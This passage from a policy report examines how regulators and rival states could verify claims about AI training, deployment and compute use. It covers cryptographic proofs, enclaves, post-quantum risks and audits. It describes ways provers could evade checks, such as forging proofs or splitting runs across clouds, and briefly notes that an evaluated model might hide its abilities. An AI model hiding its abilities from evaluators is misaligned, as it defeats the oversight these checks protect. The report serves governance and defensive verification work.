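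Formal verification offers much stronger protection than testing. Programmers specify exactly what the verifier should accept, and a proof checker such as Lean checks a proof that the code accepts nothing else. Verifying a few thousand lines of code this way has traditionally taken experts years, but AI systems now write long Lean proofs. The verifier is also small compared with the prover, and soundness depends mainly on the verifier and the equations that describe the model. Errors in the prover's code can make honest proofs fail or leak the weights, which mainly affects the developer.

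Someone still has to read the formal statement. Szeider checked the statement that OpenAI had verified for its 3-SAT result and found it correct, but for a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. That difference was harmless, but in a proof about a model, a statement that omitted the sampling step would be just as easy to verify and would leave room for cheating.

Flaws of this kind are dangerous because a forged proof looks like a valid one, so a regulator that relies entirely on proofs would not notice the forgery. If the regulator also reran a small random sample of the proved answers on a trusted cluster, a mismatch would indicate a failure in the proof system.

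### Old proofs and old secrets

A prover that learns to forge proofs in 2030 can't change a proof that several independent archives recorded in 2026, so the old proof remains good evidence. An undated signature loses its value as evidence, because once the signature scheme is broken, a prover could sign a new document and claim it was years old. Attestations from enclaves therefore need trustworthy timestamps too.

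Evidence may be unsafe from the date someone first found the break, which may be long before the public hears of it. Anthropic and OpenAI are deliberately withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. A verifier can only guess how far back its evidence might be unsafe, and would have to allow for others who found the break and never announced it.

The ability to find hash collisions doesn't by itself let a prover replace the data behind an old, honest commitment that nobody has opened yet. To use a collision, the prover has to prepare both versions of the data before committing. Replacing the data later requires finding a second input that matches a given hash, which is much harder. Researchers first published collisions for the older hash function MD5 in 2004, but they still can't find such a second input in practice. A verifier that gets some warning can ask the prover to commit to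 the same data again with a new hash function before the old one fails completely.

Secrets can't be renewed in this way. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, as Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. The original proof-of-learning scheme has the prover publish its encrypted training log. If the encryption failed ten years later, anyone who had kept a copy could read the data and the weights. Publishing only a hash of the log would avoid this.

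Some commitments keep their secret forever. A common one on elliptic curves is

C = mG + rH

where m is the secret, r is a random number, and G and H are fixed points. For every possible m there is an r that gives the same C, so C reveals nothing about m even to someone who can compute any discrete logarithm. That person could, however, open C to a different m. Other commitments have the opposite property: nobody can ever open them to a second value, but enough computing power would reveal the secret.

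No commitment can guarantee both that its contents stay secret and that they can't be changed if the attacker has unlimited computing power. A developer will usually prefer guaranteed secrecy, and a verifier will usually prefer a guarantee against changes. The developer's case is stronger for personal data, which stays sensitive for decades, than for a model's weights, which newer models may make nearly worthless within a few years. The verifier can limit its own risk by having commitments opened or renewed regularly.

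### Quantum computers and the alternatives

A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms quickly, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Hash functions would be much less vulnerable. The best known general quantum attack would find an input that matches a given SHA-256 hash in about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, and even 2¹²⁸ steps is too many to be feasible.

Elliptic curves may be broken sooner, without a quantum computer. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the engineer Filippo Valsorda, who took the NSA's warning as a sign that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Nobody has confirmed this, but a regulator choosing a proof system today has little reason to pick one that depends on these curves.

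The main post-quantum standards for encryption and signatures rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The standards use lattices with extra structure to keep keys small. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. It still recommends moving to the standards because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less work, but it expects the attack to improve. It found the results reassuring about lattices without the extra structure.

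Hashes seem the safest foundation where they suffice. Xia and colleagues describe hash-based proofs as plausibly post-quantum, though these proofs are larger than elliptic-curve ones. However, some systems replace SHA-256 with newer hash functions such as Poseidon2, which are easier to handle inside a proof but which researchers have spent fewer years trying to break.

Hash-based signatures are also large. The smallest in the US standard take 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature. Signing every step of a 100,000-step training run would produce about 786 megabytes of signatures, far less than the terabytes of checkpoints.

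Encrypting weights for an enclave requires a kind of encryption that hashes alone aren't known to provide. CIRG encourages hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics. If a developer encrypts its weights this way, an attacker has to break both schemes to read them.

Any of these choices could turn out badly, so the ability to switch matters as much as the choice. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) calls this agility the real measure of readiness. Proof systems are fairly agile, because designers can usually keep the sumcheck part and replace only the commitment. The provider then has to commit to its weights again and show that the old and new commitments contain the same weights, or the model's safety certificate no longer applies. It should do this while the old commitment is still sound.

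Chips are much harder to change. Intel's enclaves have signed their reports with a 256-bit curve and AMD's with a 384-bit one, using keys that ultimately depend on secrets fixed in the factory. If Valsorda is right, Intel's would be at risk first. A firmware update might add a new signature scheme, but the chip would have to prove that the new key was its own, which it could do only while its old signatures were still trustworthy. If a chip can't switch in time, the verifier would need to inspect the machine in person or have the operator replace it.

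## Which governance claims each method could verify

Some claims about AI need much less evidence than others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into four tasks. The verifier may have to confirm that models and outputs were produced as declared, confirm the results of tests on them, account for all the computing in known data centres, and rule out hidden data centres. To check that a company serves the model it advertises, a verifier only has to confirm that the outputs came from that model. To check that nobody trains a model above some limit, it also has to account for chips that the prover may never have declared.

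### How ready the methods are

Ansari rated 40 mechanisms for AI governance on a four-point scale in two taxonomies published in 2026, one of hardware mechanisms in April and one of inference mechanisms in September. The April taxonomy ties the scale to technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how close an invention is to everyday use.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples from the 20 hardware mechanisms | The 20 inference mechanisms |
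|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working or commercial version exists | Physical inspection, cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring | 15, including usage records, access controls and output filters |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs integration or scaling up, roughly 2–3 years | Chip registries, attestation with commercial enclaves | 2: enclave attestation of inference, classification of workloads |
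| Requires R&D | Key components are missing, roughly 5–10 years | Proof-of-learning, counters of operations built into chips | 2: zero-knowledge proofs, hardware certificates for each output |
| Speculative | Only a concept exists | Training runs that start only if several parties sign | 1: energy monitoring for each request |

Fifteen of the 20 inference mechanisms have a commercial foundation, but most of those are records and controls that the provider operates, so fewer than fifteen would help a regulator catch a dishonest company. Ansari also rated each mechanism against opponents of different strengths. Against a state that runs its own servers, Ansari rated 17 inadequate and none adequate. The other three, enclave attestation, signed records of a model's tool use, and rate limits, gave partial protection.

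The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the September mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five, and the second was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. Seven ratings are too few for either figure to be reliable.

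The people who build these systems are more optimistic, and the evidence on speed supports them. Ansari classed zero-knowledge proofs of inference as research because their overhead was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use and none of four large vendors offered them, according to vendor documents from May. By November, FlashProve and Sable had brought the overhead below 100 times, which is practical for a company that proves only a sample of its answers. By Ansari's definitions, these proofs are now closer to near-term. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about three years, while Ansari's rating implies five to ten.

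Optimism about treaties has less support. Amodo writes that verification technology can let the United States and China both slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other. But builders have mostly tested their systems with honest provers or against attacks they devised themselves. Ansari assumed a hostile operator where the literature didn't consider one. Faster proofs don't help detect a secret model that a state runs on other machines, so the low ratings against states still stand.

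### The model served is the model evaluated

Customers, regulators and outside evaluators have reasons to check that the AI system a provider deploys is the one that was evaluated. The provider has to show that the weights behind its answers have the same hash as the weights covered by the evaluator's signed result, and that the system prompt, filters and tools also match.

Recomputation is the simplest method if someone the provider trusts can hold the weights. Otherwise, an enclave can sign every answer, and zero-knowledge proofs of a small random sample can provide a second check.

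When a provider is willing to cooperate, the main obstacle is the lack of a product. Cloud companies sell servers with enclaves, but none of the four vendors Ansari studied lets customers of its model service check an attestation for each answer. Ansari attributes this to the vendors' choices, not to missing technology. Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning, but they designed the signatures for their own servers to check when a conversation continues. Outsiders can't yet use them to establish which model wrote an answer.

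Spot checks also require someone to keep the prompts, but some customers choose a service because it deletes them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the provider send the verifier hashes of its traffic, and that the verifier randomly pick which data the provider must keep. The provider could then delete everything else, and delete the sample too after a few days if nothing looked wrong. Storing all the text for a month would cost only around 0.01% as much as running the model.

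### Training stayed below a legal threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and imposes extra duties on the developer. A US executive order required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations until it was revoked in January 2025. Britain has no statutory threshold. According to Ansari, none of these governments has an independent technical way to check how much computation a training run used, so they rely on what developers report.

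A developer can show that it went above a threshold by proving that it ran enough genuine training steps to reach it. Developers have more reason to claim that they stayed below one, which is harder to prove. The regulator needs evidence that there were no further steps, and that the starting weights didn't come from an earlier run that nobody counted.

In clear cases, a regulator may not need any cryptography. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and Ansari rates these records as currently deployable. Suppose they show that a developer had 2,000 H100s for 50 days. At a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, those chips could have performed at most 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so a 16-bit run must have been below the EU threshold. With 8-bit numbers the chips are about twice as fast, which raises the maximum to 1.7 × 10²⁵, and the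 records alone can't show that the run was below the threshold.

The records also fail if a developer splits its work among several cloud companies that don't share their records. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 jobs of 10²² each. A developer with its own data centres has no cloud company to report on it.

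For runs close to the threshold, the most precise method would be a running count of operations inside a zero-knowledge proof, but nobody has built one yet. In the meantime, a regulator could require developers to commit to their training logs. This adds little overhead, and a developer that understated its total would have to keep its later claims consistent with a log it could no longer change.

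### The developer used the declared data and procedures

Copyright holders want to know that a developer didn't train on their work, and a hospital may want to know that a medical model was trained only on approved records. A regulator might require certain safety training. To prove such claims, the developer has to show that it committed to the training data and code in advance and that this data and code produced the model. If the claim is that something was left out, the developer also has to show that nothing else was used in training.

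Developers can make the commitments today. Researchers have tried the tests and proofs that would check them, but only on models much smaller than the leading ones. Ansari rates proofs of training as needing research, which still seems right for the largest models.

Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer could design code or data specifically to fool a verifier who replays only part of a run. They list tests for such tricks among the open problems.

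### The evaluation of a secret model was honest

A regulator that relies on someone else's test has to know that the result came from the stated model and questions, and that neither side changed them. An enclave suits this best because it keeps both the weights and the questions secret.

The evaluation tools that large vendors sell don't sign their results. Ansari therefore rates evaluation reporting as deployable, but cryptographically attested results as needing research. The August trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite suggest the second rating is too cautious when the developer cooperates and the model fits on one GPU. It remains reasonable for the largest models, and for developers the evaluator suspects of cheating.

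The developer also has to worry that a secret test might not do what the evaluator says it does. Harack and colleagues call for "meta-evaluations", which would examine private test code and data to show that they serve their declared purpose. They accept that these checks will never be perfect, but expect them to make evaluations much harder to falsify. If the two sides are rival states, such checks may matter as much as the security of the enclave.

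### The company divided its compute as it says

In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposed that AI companies regularly publish how they use their computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to slow down by limiting the computing they spend on AI research, and argues that nobody could enforce this limit without such disclosures. He thinks limiting only large training runs would be less effective, because algorithms would keep improving in the meantime and progress could jump as soon as someone approved the next run.

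Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure:

1. The company logs every job, with details such as its GPU-hours, its owner, the type of chip and the code or model involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and estimates how much capacity was idle.
3. AI classifiers and staff separate work that improves the models' capabilities from everything else.
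4. The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen research projects that it says don't improve capabilities.
5. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In one example, a company that isn't holding back uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training data. A company that has slowed down uses 20% for capabilities research and 51% for serving customers.

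Lifland explains that the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see follows the claimed split and that the company isn't using other, hidden compute. Commitments would stop a company from rewriting its log, and recomputation could confirm that jobs labelled as answers to customers really were answers. Power measurements and network taps could reveal work missing from the log. None of these methods would help if the company did its research on someone else's chips, or had another company's model do the research for it.

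Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure, but they base this estimate on argument rather than a trial audit.

If the 6% margin of error is a share of a company's total compute, an audit could easily tell whether the company uses 66% of its compute for research or 20%. The audit would work less well for a cap of 10%, an example Lifland gives, because a company could do 60% more research than the cap allows. It also couldn't rule out a secret training run. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in about five days.

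Dean and Larsen want companies to publish in a form that carries legal penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in applying the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad, so the state's approach could spread. Legal liability would give an executive who signs the disclosure a reason to find out whether staff have hidden anything, which cryptography can't do.

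### A rival state keeps to a limit on training

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends moving from domestic limits to international ones as early as feasible. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from MIRI, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Governments have much more modest plans. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

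To verify a limit, each state would have to check the other's declared training runs, account for the rest of the computing in known data centres and look for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps that record the data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, combined with replays of declared work
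- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A full version of any layer could in principle verify compliance without the others, and together they would cover each other's weaknesses. Three layers that each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation would together have an 87.5% chance of detecting it, if their failures were independent. The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Their analysis covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

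Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states couldn't verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate already assumes that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, and that militaries will use AI for secret work.

In their design, the chips' own security features or separate devices on the network would produce commitments to all the data involved. Both states would together build and guard a neutral data centre, which would check the data behind those commitments. They think states could design, build and install the separate devices after perhaps only several months of focused work. New features inside AI chips would take years. Ansari cites an estimate that counters of operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

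In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues start from the claims a government might want to check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and note that the mechanisms vary in maturity. They conclude that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. They also consider how the two countries could trust the research itself, which matters because a state is unlikely to rely on a device that only its rival has tested.

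Better monitoring does not always make an agreement easier to reach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a US–China agreement to declare all training runs above a certain size. To check compliance, inspectors might need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same information would show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where its weak points are. A state that feared spying would restrict access, which would leave its rival less certain that it was complying. Opponents of the agreement could then demand more intrusive checks, which would increase the fear of spying.

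A check must also find a forbidden run before the state has finished and copied the model, or the other side will learn of the violation too late to prevent it. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days, so monthly inspections would be far too slow for a limit of that size. A proof that arrived a week after the run would also be of little use, even if it were perfect.

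### What no proof settles

A valid proof that a developer kept to a limit doesn't show that the limit was set at the right level. Ansari estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, an ability level that took 10²⁵ training operations to reach would take about 10²⁴ two years later. Even so, some researchers Ansari cites recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly.

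Developers can also make a model more capable without exceeding the threshold. A company could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller one below the threshold. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, points out that models trained below a threshold can match the strongest ones if they do more computation when answering. Ansari notes that the EU, US and UK thresholds all ignored this kind of computation. Thresholds can still identify developers that deserve a closer look, but a regulator needs separate evidence about what their models can do.

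The line between capabilities research and other work is just as hard to settle by proof. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, including safety research that does so as a side effect, but they admit they can't define it crisply. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. A signed log could show that such a project used 12,000 GPU-hours and which code it ran, but someone would still have to classify the work. Their broad definition makes it harder to disguise capabilities research as safety work, but it also means a strict cap would restrict some useful safety research.

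When a replay doesn't match, the two sides may agree on the rule and the measurement but disagree about what went wrong. Rounding and random seeds can explain many mismatches, and exact replay would rule out those explanations. Faulty chips would remain a possible cause, and experts disagree widely about how common their errors are. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found between 1 and 30 memory errors per billion device-hours. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million GPU-hours, so those rates would imply less than one such error in the whole run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of that size. The studies counted only memory errors, which may explain part of the gap, but a verifier needs a much better estimate before accusing anyone.

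With a reliable estimate of how often honest hardware fails a check, the two sides could agree in advance on when to investigate. Suppose honest hardware fails one check in 10,000, and the verifier makes 10,000 checks and investigates if five or more fail. It would investigate an honest prover about 0.4% of the time. If the prover had also falsified one in 1,000 of the checked items, the verifier would expect 11 failures and would miss the cheating about 1.5% of the time. But if the true fault rate were ten times as high, the verifier would investigate nearly every honest prover under the same rule.

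Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier investigating a suspicious site first ask the prover for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission like those in past arms-control agreements. The verifier could then check the site more intensively, ask to see more of the data or, in an extreme case, demand that the prover switch off its chips during the inquiry. The inconvenience of an investigation would also encourage honest provers to keep their equipment in order.

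How much doubt to accept remains a political choice. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could describe how often an earthquake might look like an explosion, but neither number came from them. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

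The table below sets out the position for each claim in December 2026.

| Claim | Most suitable method | Overhead | Readiness | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The served model is the evaluated one | Rerunning a sample, or enclave attestation with proofs of a sample | Under 1% to rerun 1% of answers; a few percent for an enclave | Usable now for open models; near-term for closed ones | The log is complete; the chip's keys are safe |
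| Training stayed below a threshold | Cloud records in clear cases; a running count in zero-knowledge proofs in close ones | Very little for records; an estimated 2–10% for the count | Records now; the count needs research | There were no undeclared runs or uncounted earlier models |
| The developer used the declared data and procedures | Commitments, memorisation tests and replays | 1.3% of training computation, plus replays | Commitments now; tests only on models up to 1 billion parameters | The data's labels are true; nobody slipped in a little extra |
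| The evaluation of a secret model was honest | An enclave that both sides have checked | A few percent; 33–38% with access to internal values | Pilots with cooperative developers | The test measures the danger; the model didn't hide its abilities |
| The company divided its compute as it says | Committed logs and an outside audit, with technical spot checks | Not yet measured | Proposal, with an estimated error of about 6% | The company classified its research honestly and used no outside compute |
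| A rival state keeps to a training limit | Network taps, sensors and a neutral data centre, with inspections and intelligence | Not yet known at full scale | About five years of serious effort | There are no large hidden data centres; the parties can settle ambiguous findings |
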